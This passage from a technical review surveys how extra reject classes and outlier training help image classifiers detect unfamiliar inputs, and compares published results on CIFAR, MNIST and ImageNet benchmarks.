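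In the retraining experiments, a small network generated each image by turning every pixel's position into a shade or colour, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. Nguyen and colleagues put these images in an extra class, trained a new network and ran the search again.

For MNIST, they first added 6,000 fooling images, about as many as there are examples of each digit. The search still found unrecognisable patterns that the new network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. They repeated the process for 15 rounds, adding 1,000 images each time until the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, and the search continued to succeed.

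For ImageNet, the researchers added an extra class of 9,000 fooling images to a training set with about 1,300 photographs per class. After one round of retraining, the median confidence for images found by a new search fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Retraining did not prevent fooling when the extra class was not made about seven times larger than the others.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that generated patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits, which are also simple shapes. To check what the ImageNet network had learned, they gave it 70 pictures from Picbreeder, a website where people had used the same kind of generator to create recognisable pictures. The network had never trained on pictures like these, but it assigned 45 of them to the extra class, evidently because it had learned to recognise the generator's style.

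This makes the ImageNet result weaker evidence about boundaries. The second search could only produce patterns in a style that the network now recognised, so it reveals little about images in other styles. Fooling images also lie far from the training data, so the experiments test how far the known classes extend beyond that data, not whether a gap has opened between neighbouring classes. The MNIST result shows that even far from the training data, an extra class can remove the fooling images found so far and still leave others to be found.

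### Altering unrelated images

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, tested both kinds of boundary in the same networks. To test whether a background class can keep unrelated images out of the known classes, they altered such images to make a CIFAR-10 network give them a chosen known label. They also altered CIFAR-10 images to make the network give them a chosen wrong label, which should succeed less often if there is a gap between the known classes.

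All the networks had robust training, meaning they trained on altered pictures with the correct labels. Some also had a background class of 5,000 images from one outside collection, and the researchers altered these images during training too. One network had a separate background class for each of four collections. VOC12 is a collection of everyday photographs, and the internet photographs came from a service that supplies random pictures.

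Sehwag and colleagues calculated the changes to each picture using the network being tested. They let each colour value change by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 and chose the target class at random. The table shows the share of altered pictures that the network assigned to the target class, so lower is better.

| Background images | ImageNet pictures | VOC12 pictures | Gaussian noise | CIFAR-10 pictures |
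|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 54.9% | 88.6% | 22.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 42.9% | 51.2% | 72.2% | 24.4% |
| ImageNet | 7.4% | 36.3% | 0% | 21.2% |
| VOC12 | 15.8% | 32.2% | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| Internet photographs | 39.1% | 54.5% | 42.3% | 23.2% |
| All four | 8.6% | 31.6% | 0% | 21.1% |

Background classes often made it much harder to pass off unrelated pictures as known ones. The benefit sometimes extended to collections not used in training. For example, training on VOC12 lowered the rate at which ImageNet pictures were passed off as known ones from 44.9% to 15.8%. Training on handwritten digits helped little with photographs. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures fell by at most one percentage point with one background collection and by 3.1 points with all four.

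The rate for altered CIFAR-10 pictures hardly changed. With 1,000 test images, a rate of 23% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. When the alterations could be twice as large, the rate was 65.6% without a background class and between 63.7% and 65.6% with one. The background classes pushed unrelated pictures out of the known regions but did not noticeably increase the distance from one known class to another.

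The results differ in a harder version of the test, where the target is the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. With the larger changes, the success rate on CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 48.6% to 24.7% when the network had all four background classes. It fell to 28.5% with handwritten digits alone, but only to between 42.6% and 47.3% with any one collection of photographs. Some distant known classes may have become harder to reach. Or the least likely class for a photograph may sometimes have been the background class of digits, which would make the comparison misleading.

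Robust training already makes the known classes harder to reach from one another, so it may have left little room for a background class to improve on. A background class might make more difference in a network trained without robust training.

### Measuring the distances

A direct test would be to train the same network with and without an extra class, then compare how far test photographs are from the nearest boundary and from the nearest other known class. A non-exhaustive literature search up to 2026 found no study that did this for natural images with an extra class trained on noise or unrelated pictures.

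The missing comparison is not due to a lack of methods, because researchers often estimate distances to boundaries for other purposes:

- *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) uses such distances to detect unfamiliar images with networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 200 ImageNet classes.
- *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) reports that handwritten digits lie on average 1.1 units farther from the boundary of a digit classifier than pictures of clothing do.
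- *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) compares the distance from CIFAR images to the boundary with the lead of the largest logit over the next, in networks with robust training.

The closest available comparison is an extra class trained on perturbed images, which *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) proposed as a way to detect such images. This class should be able to open a gap because its training examples lie just across the boundaries of an ordinary network, but those examples may cover only some directions. When Abbasi and colleagues trained an extra class for CIFAR-10 on images from one perturbation method, it rejected every image from that method and two close variants, but only 14% and 1.5% of the images from two other methods.

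Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt the system of Grosse and colleagues and measured how it affected the distances. On MNIST, the extra class caught 98.5% of perturbed test digits when they calculated the perturbations on the original network. They then used the new network to search for small changes that would make it classify an image as another digit rather than the extra class, and found such changes for every image.

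The average distance to the altered digit was 10% larger in the new network (2.26 units) than in the original (2.05 units). The extra class evidently blocked the routes that the first search used, but other routes were only slightly longer. These figures are upper limits on the true distances, since even a good search can miss the nearest point.

The measured distance to another digit's region depends heavily on the search method. Roos's typical shift of 0.2 per pixel moves a digit by up to 5.6 units, nearly three times the average distance that Carlini and Wagner found. The networks and target classes differed, but the comparison suggests that the single-step method missed much closer parts of other digits' regions. A reject region that stops those single steps could still leave other digits' regions close by.

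Carlini and Wagner report an increase of less than 5% on CIFAR-10. In a related test on an ordinary network, the average distance from a CIFAR-10 picture to an altered version with another label was 0.169 units, a change too small to see. Five percent of that distance is less than 0.01 units.

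## Which pictures should the extra class be trained on?

Any set of outliers is a small sample of "everything else", and training the extra class on it teaches the network whatever separates that sample from the known classes. If the outliers are too easy to recognise, as random noise is, the network learns little of use. If they are too similar to the known classes, they may accidentally include pictures from those classes, and the network learns to reject pictures it should accept. Research on choosing outliers covers both extra classes and other detectors, and both have this problem.

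### Noise and real photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues tried several sources of outliers for uniform-target training, which has no extra class. They added noise to images and used the results as outliers, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected unfamiliar images no better than before. They mention this attempt only briefly, and their detailed figures compare artificially generated images with real ones:

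| Known classes | Measure | No outliers | Generated images | Generated, then real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 (reversed) | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 (reversed) | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

In the reversed FPR95, the false positives are familiar images that were rejected. The real images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. For the last column, Hendrycks and colleagues took the network trained on generated images and fine-tuned it on the real ones. This fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

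Training on real photographs also helped the network detect noise, but training on noisy images didn't help it detect other unfamiliar pictures. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, fine-tuning on web images cut the reversed FPR95 from 47.6% to 0.5% for noise in which every value is one of two extremes, from 28.8% to 4.8% for house numbers, and from 42.8% to 12.2% for textures.

The variety of the outlier images mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 or 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes and measured AUPR, a score like AUROC but for which guessing gets about 17% in their tests. AUPR was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Using the 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10's ten classes as outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier, while the same number of varied web images worked almost as well as the much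 larger set.

### Unfamiliar pictures that resemble the known classes

Varied photographs work less well when the unfamiliar pictures resemble the known classes. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) split collections of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds into known and held-out types, with 90 to 200 known types in each. A bird classifier, for example, had to reject bird species that were not in its training data, as well as pictures of cars, aircraft and butterflies.

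With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, most detectors caught more than about 80% of the pictures from other collections. On three of the four datasets, every detector caught fewer than 30% of the pictures of held-out types. Training on outliers consistently improved detection of pictures from other collections, but it did not reliably beat the largest-probability baseline on held-out types.

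Zhang and colleagues plotted the network's features to find out why. The training outliers surrounded the pictures from other collections, even though the researchers had removed any outliers resembling those collections. The held-out types were spread over a much wider area, and many lay close to or inside the clusters of known classes, where there were few outliers. The plots have only two dimensions, so they are a rough guide.

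To fix this, they mix each outlier with a known-class picture, either by averaging the pixels or by pasting part of one picture into the other. If the mixture is 70% a known bird and 30% an outlier, the target gives that species a probability of 0.7 and shares the other 0.3 equally among all the known species. Confidence should then fall gradually as pictures become less like the known classes. Mixing improved detection on all four datasets, especially of the held-out types.

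The method has no extra class, but one could presumably add one and give it the remaining 0.3 instead. This would be a softer version of the approach of Roos and Abbasi and colleagues, who assigned averages of two known pictures entirely to the extra class.

### Generating outliers around the known classes

Another approach is to generate outliers just outside the known classes. Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. They trained it together with the classifier:

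1. A generator turns random numbers into images.
2. A discriminator learns to tell these images from the training images, and the generator learns to fool it. This pulls the generated images towards the known classes.
3. The generator also incurs a penalty when the classifier is confident about a generated image. This pushes the images away from the middle of each class.
4. The classifier learns the correct labels for the training images and equal probabilities for the generated ones.

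The two forces on the generator should leave its images at the edge of the known classes. The classifier uses uniform-target training, so it has no extra class.

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) found in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* that the generated images did not surround the data. In Lee and colleagues' toy demonstration, the classifier had already trained on outliers close to the known classes, so it could guide the generator to the edge of the data. Vernekar and colleagues repeated the idea without this earlier training, using two classes on opposite parts of a sphere's surface. The outliers covered only part of the edge, as in their earlier two-dimensional tests. The training objective rewards the generator for finding places where the classifier is uncertain, but doesn't require it to find all of them.

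Vernekar and colleagues instead generated outliers with a variational autoencoder. For MNIST, its encoder compresses each digit to eight numbers, so the pictures its decoder can produce form a curved eight-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional pixel space. They generated some outliers off this surface and others on it, at the edge of the data.

To step off the surface:

1. Encode a training picture x and calculate how each of the 784 pixels changes when each of the eight numbers changes slightly. The resulting 784-by-8 table, called the Jacobian, gives the directions that run along the surface.
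2. Choose a random direction v, of length 1, perpendicular to all of these. There are 784 − 8 = 776 independent directions to combine.
3. Create the outlier x + βv, where β is a random number between 0.1 and 1.

A sheet of paper in a room is a simpler case. Two directions run along the sheet, and the most direct way off it is perpendicular to it. In the digit pictures, the steps mostly changed background pixels, because those pixels rarely vary among genuine digits.

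To sample the edge of the data on the surface:

1. Encode all the training pictures of one class and fit a normal distribution to the results.
2. Find the ellipsoid around its centre that contains 95% of the pictures.
3. Choose random points on the ellipsoid and decode them into pictures, which tend to look like malformed digits.

Vernekar and colleagues then trained an extra class on both sets of outliers. The table gives the usual FPR95, not the reversed one. In the last two rows, five of the ten digits or clothing types are known classes and the other five are unfamiliar.

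| Known classes | Unfamiliar pictures | No outliers | GAN outliers, uniform targets | Autoencoder outliers, extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits | Handwritten letters | 28.0% | 31.0% | 1.6% |
| Ten digits | Printed letters | 13.1% | 26.5% | 0.0% |
| Ten digits | Clothing | 1.6% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Ten digits | Uniform noise | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23.0% |
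| Five clothing types | Other clothing types | 73.5% | 55.8% | 19.7% |

The autoencoder method did far better on letters, while the GAN method did worse than using no outliers. The result for printed letters is less convincing because the researchers used those letters to tune their method for digits.

The 1.6% FPR95 for handwritten letters also needs some caution, because the network may have picked up on differences in how the two collections were prepared as well as shape. If the 26 letters are equally common, about 3.8% of the pictures show the letter O, which is hard to tell from a zero. A detector that judged only by shape and accepted 95% of zeros would accept most of the Os, so its FPR95 would probably be above 3%.

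The method greatly reduced the error on held-out clothing but did not help with held-out digits. An unseen digit might be well inside the region that the edge samples surround, since a 9 can look much like a 4. Vernekar and colleagues tested only greyscale pictures and left colour photographs to later work. They acknowledge that covering all 776 directions around every training picture would take a lot of computation, but found that a small number of outliers was enough for digits.

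### Removing the object from a training picture

An engineer can also make outliers by editing the training photographs. Kim, Kong and colleagues, in *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), began by noting that networks partly recognise objects by their usual surroundings. A CIFAR-10 network labelled pictures of the sea "ship" with a confidence of about 0.6. A picture with a ship's surroundings but no ship should therefore make a useful outlier, and they produced such pictures in four steps:

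1. Use the trained classifier to calculate how much each part of a training picture contributes to its label, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Erase every part that scores at least 0.3.
3. Fill the hole by extending the surrounding colours inwards.
4. During training, replace about half of these pictures with an enlarged patch taken from far away from the filled hole, because the filling can leave visible traces.

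Kim and colleagues froze the original classifier and trained a small network on its features to reject outliers. One version has an extra class and the other gives a yes-or-no answer. In both versions, the original classifier still labels the accepted pictures, so the boundaries between the known classes don't change.

They compared their method with others on the same network design. The table gives the average AUROC over six sets of unfamiliar images, mostly very different from the training images, such as house numbers, textures and scenes. Some of the averages are calculated from their results for the individual sets.

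| Outliers | Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Largest probability | 91.2% | 75.0% |
| GAN images | Uniform targets | 76.9% | 66.0% |
| Noise and shuffled pixels, adversarially altered | Uniform targets | 90.5% | 75.6% |
| Training pictures without the object | Extra class | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Training pictures without the object | Yes-or-no output | 97.8% | 93.1% |
| Real web images | Uniform targets | 98.3% | 84.6% |

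Noise made almost no difference, which agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues, and GAN images made detection worse. Edited pictures did slightly worse than web images on CIFAR-10 but much better on CIFAR-100. The detectors differ as well as the outliers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures. But Kim and colleagues also measured distances in the classifier's feature space and found that the GAN images were farther from the CIFAR-10 training pictures than the edited ones, so the GAN had apparently failed to produce images close to the known classes.

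Erasing the class-defining part of each picture, rather than a random part, may matter less than the method's description suggests. On CIFAR-10, the extra-class version had an AUROC of 95.2% when the researchers erased a random part and 95.3% when they erased the part that mattered most to the classifier. Filling the hole left by that part raised the AUROC to 96.3%, and adding the patches raised it to 97.0%. A blank hole, like noise, makes an outlier easy to spot, so filling it forces the network to learn something else. The researchers didn't fill the random holes, so the choice of which part to erase might matter more when the holes are filled.

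### Selecting hard outliers from a large pool

With millions of web images available, the network can choose its own outliers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, trained an extra class on the pictures that it found hard to reject. Before each epoch on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, their method:

1. draws 400,000 random candidates from 80 Million Tiny Images;
2. calculates the extra class's probability for each one;
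3. sorts the candidates from the lowest probability to the highest, so that those most like the known classes come first;
4. skips a fixed share of the list and trains on the next 100,000.

For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues skipped the first 12.5% of candidates, so the network trained on candidates 50,001 to 150,000. They also altered half of the outliers in each batch to make them harder to reject, so the extra class would resist small deliberate changes. With random outliers and otherwise the same training, the average FPR95 on unaltered images was 2.65% for CIFAR-10 and 51.50% for CIFAR-100. Selecting the outliers lowered it to 1.69% and 32.30%.

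The hardest outliers were not always the best ones to use:

| Share of list skipped | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | 2.24% | 44.38% |
| 12.5% | 1.30% | 1.69% | 26.91% |
| 25% | 1.36% | 2.34% | 32.43% |
| 50% | 2.11% | 4.03% | 32.30% |
| 75% | 2.91% | 5.35% | 38.56% |

When the known classes were house numbers, the hardest outliers gave the lowest FPR95. Chen and colleagues explain that, for CIFAR, the web collection contains near-duplicates of the known classes, and these come first in the sorted list. When they switched to a shrunken version of ImageNet with far fewer near-duplicates, the hardest outliers were best in all three cases, and FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell to 15.49%.

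On CIFAR-100, even the easiest quarter of the candidates did better than randomly chosen ones, at 38.56% compared with 51.50%. This suggests that much of the benefit came from avoiding pictures of known classes rather than from finding hard outliers. On CIFAR-10, the easiest quarter did worse than random selection, so difficulty mattered there.

A training set probably needs some easy outliers as well as hard ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave hard outliers more weight in uniform-target training, the network got better at detecting the hardest unfamiliar images but slightly worse at detecting noise.

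### What happens when outliers contain known classes

The effect of such contamination depends on which known classes appear among the outliers. Suppose a ten-class network trains on 1,000 known-class pictures, including 100 cats, and 1,000 outliers, which by accident also include 100 cats. Half of the cat pictures then have the label "none of the known classes". If the two sets of cats look alike, an ideal network gives the extra class a probability of 0.5 for a clear cat picture, but still near zero for a clear ship picture.

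To accept 95% of familiar pictures, the threshold must let through about half of the cats. It then also accepts any unfamiliar picture to which the network assigns only a 50% probability of being an outlier. A contamination of one tenth can therefore do serious damage if it is concentrated in one class.

Contamination spread evenly over the known classes does less harm in theory. If half of the 1,000 outliers are a representative sample of the known classes, a clear picture of any known class gets a familiarity score p(in|x) of 1,000/1,500, or 0.67. Every other score shrinks too, but the pictures stay in the same order, so an ideal network's AUROC and FPR95 don't change. A real network has to learn that order from contradictory labels and may do much worse.

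Removing exact copies isn't enough. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from the web collection, but other photographs of cats and ships can remain. Which pictures count as contamination is also partly a matter of choice. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a classifier with a "cat" class should reject a leopard or recognise it as a kind of cat. An engineer who puts leopards among the outliers has decided that the classifier should reject them.

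### Outliers from modern image generators

More recent methods use diffusion models, which create images by removing noise from a random pattern in many small steps. The following experiments use versions of Stable Diffusion, which normally makes pictures from written descriptions. Because it was trained on a huge collection of web images, the outliers it generates indirectly draw on real photographs.

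Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, generate pictures from points just across the boundaries between known classes:

1. Train an image encoder so that the features of a picture match the generator's internal code for the name of its class.
2. Change each training picture's features in small steps until the predicted class changes. Keep the 5% of pictures that need the fewest steps.
3. Push their features across the boundary and two steps beyond it.
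4. Give the generator these features in place of a class name.

An energy-based detector with no extra class was trained on 1,000 generated pictures per class. Its average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 10.67%, compared with 40.31% for Dream-OOD, an earlier diffusion method, and 80.15% for the largest-probability baseline. With 100 ImageNet classes, the figures were much closer, at 35.37%, 38.76% and 48.08%.

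Features moved across one class's boundary can land in another known class. Liao and colleagues found that detection got worse when they moved features more than two steps past the boundary, and they warn that doing so may produce pictures of known classes. When they generated pictures from the selected features without moving them, FPR95 was 99.61% and AUROC was 7.83%. That AUROC means the detector scored unfamiliar pictures as more familiar than known ones about 92% of the time. The generated pictures were presumably so similar to the known classes that the detector learned to reject anything resembling those classes.

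*GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that small changes to such features have unpredictable effects on the finished picture, which may end up far from the known class or look just like it. Its method instead steers the picture while the generator is making it, starting from a description such as "a high-quality image of a hen". Each step alters the picture to raise the classifier's energy or to move the picture's features away from those of the training pictures. Varying the strength of these changes produces outliers that range from slightly odd hens to pictures with little resemblance to one.

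This method also trains an energy-based detector rather than an extra class. With 100 ImageNet classes, its FPR95 was 17.7%, about half that of Liao and colleagues' method. Much of the difference comes from a new familiarity score that Gao and colleagues introduced. With energy alone as the score, adding outliers lowered FPR95 from 48.7% to 30.8%, and the new score lowered it further to 17.7%. However, the new score depends on how the features of the whole test set differ from those of familiar pictures, and a system that receives one picture at a time would not have this information at first.

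Both teams tested their detectors on far images, such as scenes, textures, house numbers or wildlife. Outliers close to the class boundaries should be most useful for detecting near images, but these results don't show whether they are.

### Unlabelled pictures from deployment

A system in use collects the very pictures it needs to reject, mixed with pictures of known classes. Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *Medix*, filter the outliers from this mixture before training on them:

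1. Train a classifier on labelled pictures. For each one, calculate the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss rises or falls as each of the network's final weights increases. Average these lists.
2. Calculate the gradient for each unlabelled picture, treating the network's own prediction as the correct label, and take the median of each entry across all the pictures.
3. Find the pictures whose removal brings the medians closest to the labelled average, and move them to the outlier set.
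4. Repeat until removing more pictures makes little difference.

The median is useful here because a minority of extreme values affects it less than the average. For example, the values 1, 1, 2, 2 and 50 have a median of 2 and an average of 11.2. After filtering, Abbas and colleagues train a separate yes-or-no detector, so this method has no extra class either. Filtering about 15,000 pictures took 75 to 91 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor.

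In their main tests, half of the unlabelled pictures came from CIFAR and half from the collection they later used to test the detector. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, FPR95 was 0.16% on house numbers and averaged 5.42% over five collections. This is a fair test for a system that keeps receiving the same kind of unfamiliar picture, such as a camera that often photographs the same empty road, but it doesn't test whether the detector can spot kinds of pictures that were absent from its training.

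Abbas and colleagues tested on house numbers again, this time using 300,000 random web images as the unlabelled outliers. FPR95 rose from 0.16% to 41.29%. Outlier Exposure, trained on the same web images, had an FPR95 of 68.80%.

Training outliers can also overlap with test images by oversight. Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier study for training on ImageNet outliers and testing on bird and dog collections that overlap with ImageNet, which they say arguably makes detection trivial. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided a similar overlap in their larger experiments by drawing outliers from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes and removing the images that also belong to the usual 1,000-class version.

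## How well does the extra class detect unfamiliar images?

Researchers disagree about whether an extra class or uniform-target training detects unfamiliar images better, but their tests used different outliers, networks and tuning. When Bitterwolf and colleagues kept these the same, the two methods did about equally well on average, though neither was very good at detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the training images.

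### Conflicting results

In an appendix to *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Kimin Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on a VGGNet, an older convolutional design. The appendix names house numbers as the known classes, but its results match a network that learned CIFAR-10 with house numbers as outliers. The familiarity score for the extra class was s1, or one minus the extra class's probability. The table gives the AUROC:

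| Unfamiliar images | No outliers | Uniform targets | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (the training outliers) | 46.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 39.6% | 31.8% | 5.2% |
| Scenes | 40.7% | 34.8% | 5.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 10.2% | 14.1% | 0.1% |

Both methods detected house numbers almost perfectly but did worse than random guessing on everything else. The extra-class network nearly always scored a Tiny ImageNet picture as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 picture. Lee and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the training outliers. Because house numbers were the only training outliers, s1 measures how little a picture looks like a house number, and noise apparently looks even less like one than a CIFAR-10 picture does.

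The comparison wasn't quite even. The researchers tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection, and those settings included a weight on the uniform-target loss but none on the extra-class loss. The network was also unusually poor at this task. Without outliers, its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 39.6%, while Liang and colleagues had reported 95.3% for a DenseNet.

Hendrycks and colleagues used varied web images as outliers, a much better choice than house numbers. They found that outliers improved a classifier with a reject class but that it was still "not as competitive" as uniform-target training. They give no figures for the reject class, but they do for a network with an independent yes-or-no output for each known class, which they also call less competitive. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 97.1%, compared with 97.8% for the usual softmax, so the gap for the reject class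 may have been small too.

Thulasidasan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using the same network design, a Wide ResNet, and outliers from the same web collection. The table gives the reversed FPR95, which counts rejected familiar images.

| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10, uniform targets | CIFAR-10, extra class | CIFAR-100, uniform targets | CIFAR-100, extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
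| House numbers | 4.8% | 2.0% | 42.9% | 40.5% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 12.1% | 0.1% | 57.5% | 9.3% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 17.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 23.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.7% | 0.1% | 12.1% | 13.3% |

The extra class did far better on scenes. For CIFAR-100, its results on house numbers and noise had standard deviations of 12 and 15 points over five runs, so those two comparisons are effectively ties.

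However, Thulasidasan and colleagues copied the uniform-target figures from Hendrycks and colleagues, who had only fine-tuned already trained classifiers for ten epochs. Hendrycks and colleagues report in their appendix that training with outliers from the start lowered the average for CIFAR-10 from 9.5% to 6.2%. The copied figures therefore understate what uniform-target training can do, which probably explains part of the gap. The comparison also omits the test on which uniform-target training did worst with these known classes, which takes the known classes from one CIFAR collection and the unfamiliar images from the other.

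Thulasidasan and colleagues ran their own tests of several methods that need no outliers. One was an ensemble of five networks. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, its reversed FPR95 was 38.6% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 10.2% for the extra class, but on house numbers the figures were much closer, at 47.6% and 40.4%. (Some of the other comparisons are unreliable, because two columns of the CIFAR-100 table exactly repeat two others, apparently by mistake.)

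### The same network, schedule and outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the same Wide ResNet on the same schedule with each loss. They took their training outliers from OpenImages, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested on other collections. The table gives the usual FPR95, averaged over the test sets. The score s2 is the largest known-class output.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average of five settings |
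|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 53.0% | 67.6% | 60.8% |
| Uniform targets | 15.2% | 35.0% | 19.5% |
| Extra class, s1 | 18.8% | 31.1% | 19.3% |
| Extra class, s2 | 16.5% | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Separate yes-or-no output, s2 | 16.0% | 33.0% | 18.4% |

Four of the five settings pair one of the two CIFAR collections with either OpenImages or tiny web images as outliers. The fifth uses a simplified version of ImageNet. Training on outliers cut the average error by about two-thirds, whichever loss the researchers used. The outlier-trained methods in the table differ by only 1.2 points on average, and none was best in all five settings.

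This agrees with the theory that the methods estimate nearly the same quantities. It also suggests that the earlier disagreement came more from how each team trained and tested its networks than from the extra class itself.

### Near images

The averages depend heavily on which test sets the researchers included. These are the individual FPR95 results with CIFAR-100 as the known classes:

| Unfamiliar images | No outliers | Uniform targets | Extra class, s1 | Extra class, s2 |
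|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 75.5% | 47.4% | 11.6% | 37.1% |
| Classrooms | 78.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 22.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Smoothed noise | 71.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 84.6% | 93.9% | 84.5% |
| Tiny web images | 77.4% | 77.4% | 81.3% | 78.2% |

The whole improvement comes from the first four rows. On CIFAR-10 pictures, which most resemble the known classes, all three scores from outlier-trained networks did worse than the plain classifier. A detector that scored pictures at random would have an FPR95 of 95%, so s1, at 93.9%, was barely better than chance at this threshold. (No detector could do very well on the last row, because the web collection includes pictures of the known classes.)

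When the researchers swapped the two collections, training on outliers helped a little, except with s1. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 pictures was 60.4% for the plain classifier, 54.1% for uniform targets, 55.2% for s2 and 72.0% for s1.

Hendrycks and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with uniform-target training. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, their reversed FPR95 fell from 58.0% to 12.1% on computer-generated blobs but only from 64.9% to 62.1% on CIFAR-10 pictures.

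One possible reason is that the extra class learns to recognise where a picture came from as well as what it shows. The two CIFAR collections contain tiny pictures from the same source, while OpenImages has larger photographs that need shrinking to fit the network. Shrinking may leave traces, and a network that relied on them would reject new OpenImages pictures and accept anything in the CIFAR style. The network with the extra class accepted only 0.07% of new OpenImages pictures, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

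### Why the known-class probabilities help

The classifier's confidence provides information that s1 ignores. In this made-up example, m is the largest known-class probability, assuming that the picture is familiar:

| Picture shown to a CIFAR-100 network | s1 | m | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clear | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Familiar, ambiguous | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Unfamiliar, from CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
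| Unfamiliar, a house number | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

The CIFAR-10 picture looks nothing like the training outliers, so s1 ranks it as the most familiar of the four. It doesn't clearly belong to any known class either, so s2 puts it well below the clear familiar picture.

But s2 also lowers the score of the ambiguous familiar picture, to about the same level as the house number, so a threshold low enough to accept the familiar picture will tend to accept the house number too. A CIFAR-100 network misclassifies nearly a quarter of ordinary test pictures, so it has low confidence on many familiar pictures. This may be why FPR95 on house numbers rose from 11.6% with s1 to 37.1% with s2.

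When the training outliers and the unfamiliar pictures come from the same source, s1 is in theory the best score. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests plant-disease classifiers, describes an extra class in that situation as an upper bound "of sorts" on detection performance. Adding the classifier's confidence helps when the outliers differ greatly from the unfamiliar pictures, as Bitterwolf and colleagues confirmed by training with house numbers as the outliers.

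### Detection without moving the boundaries

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested whether the detector and the classifier need to share a network. They again used a yes-or-no output as the detector, and combined its result with the classifier's confidence using s3, which is closely related to s2.

| Classifier | Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | Trained alone | 21.4% | 41.9% |
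| Trained together with the detector | Trained together with the classifier | 16.1% | 33.1% |
| Trained alone | Taken from the joint network | 16.0% | 33.4% |

Joint training lowered FPR95 because learning the known classes improved the detector. The last row shows that this detector worked just as well with an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. An engineer could therefore leave an existing classifier and its decision boundaries unchanged and use a second network to reject unfamiliar images, though both networks would have to run.

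Joint training did change the classifier, however. On CIFAR-10, its confidence alone gave an FPR95 of 29.3%, down from 53.0%, even though the known-class outputs had trained only on familiar images. The outliers must have affected those outputs through the shared features. On CIFAR-100, the average hardly changed, but FPR95 on uniform noise rose from 22.6% to 97.7%, so changes in shared features can evidently also make the classifier's confidence less reliable for detecting unfamiliar images.

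### Using distances to class centres

An extra class doesn't necessarily confine the known classes to a limited region. Cho and Choo (2022), in *Towards Accurate Open-Set Recognition via Background-Class Regularization*, built that limit into the classifier. Open-set recognition is the task of labelling known classes correctly while rejecting pictures of related but unknown ones. Their network has no extra output. Each known class has a centre in the space of the last layer's features, and the class probabilities depend on the distances d from a picture's features to these centres:

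p(class c) = exp(−d_c²) / Σⱼ exp(−d_j²)

The classifier chooses the nearest centre and rejects the picture if it is too far from that centre. The accepted features therefore lie inside a set of balls around the centres. This guarantee applies only to features, since an unfamiliar picture can still produce features inside one of the balls.

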